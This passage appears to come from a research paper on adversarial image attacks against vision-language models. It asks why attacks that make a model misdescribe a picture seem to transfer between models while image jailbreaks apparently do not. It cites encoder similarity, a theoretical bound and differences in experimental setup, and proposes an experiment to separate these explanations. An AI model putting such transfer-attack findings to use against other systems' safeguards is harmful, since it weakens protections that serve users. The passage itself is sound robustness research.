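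Nie and colleagues found some evidence that different encoders have similar representations. They compared CLIP with the encoders of two open vision-language models, and the later layers were similar, though for one pair some earlier layers matched better than the final ones. They measured similarity with CKA, which doesn't change when a representation is rotated. That matters less here because the attack changes the image, not the representation. The same comparison can't be made with commercial models because their internals aren't available.

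In Zheng and colleagues' bound, D depends on the loss as well as the models, so even with the same surrogates and target it can be small for attacks that make a model misdescribe a picture and large for jailbreaks. The contrast in transfer could also arise because Schaeffer and colleagues wanted one image to work for many different requests, attacked complete vision-language models instead of encoders, and scored success differently. Running the description attack on their models would separate some of these explanations. If it transferred between those models, differences between the models could not account for the contrast.
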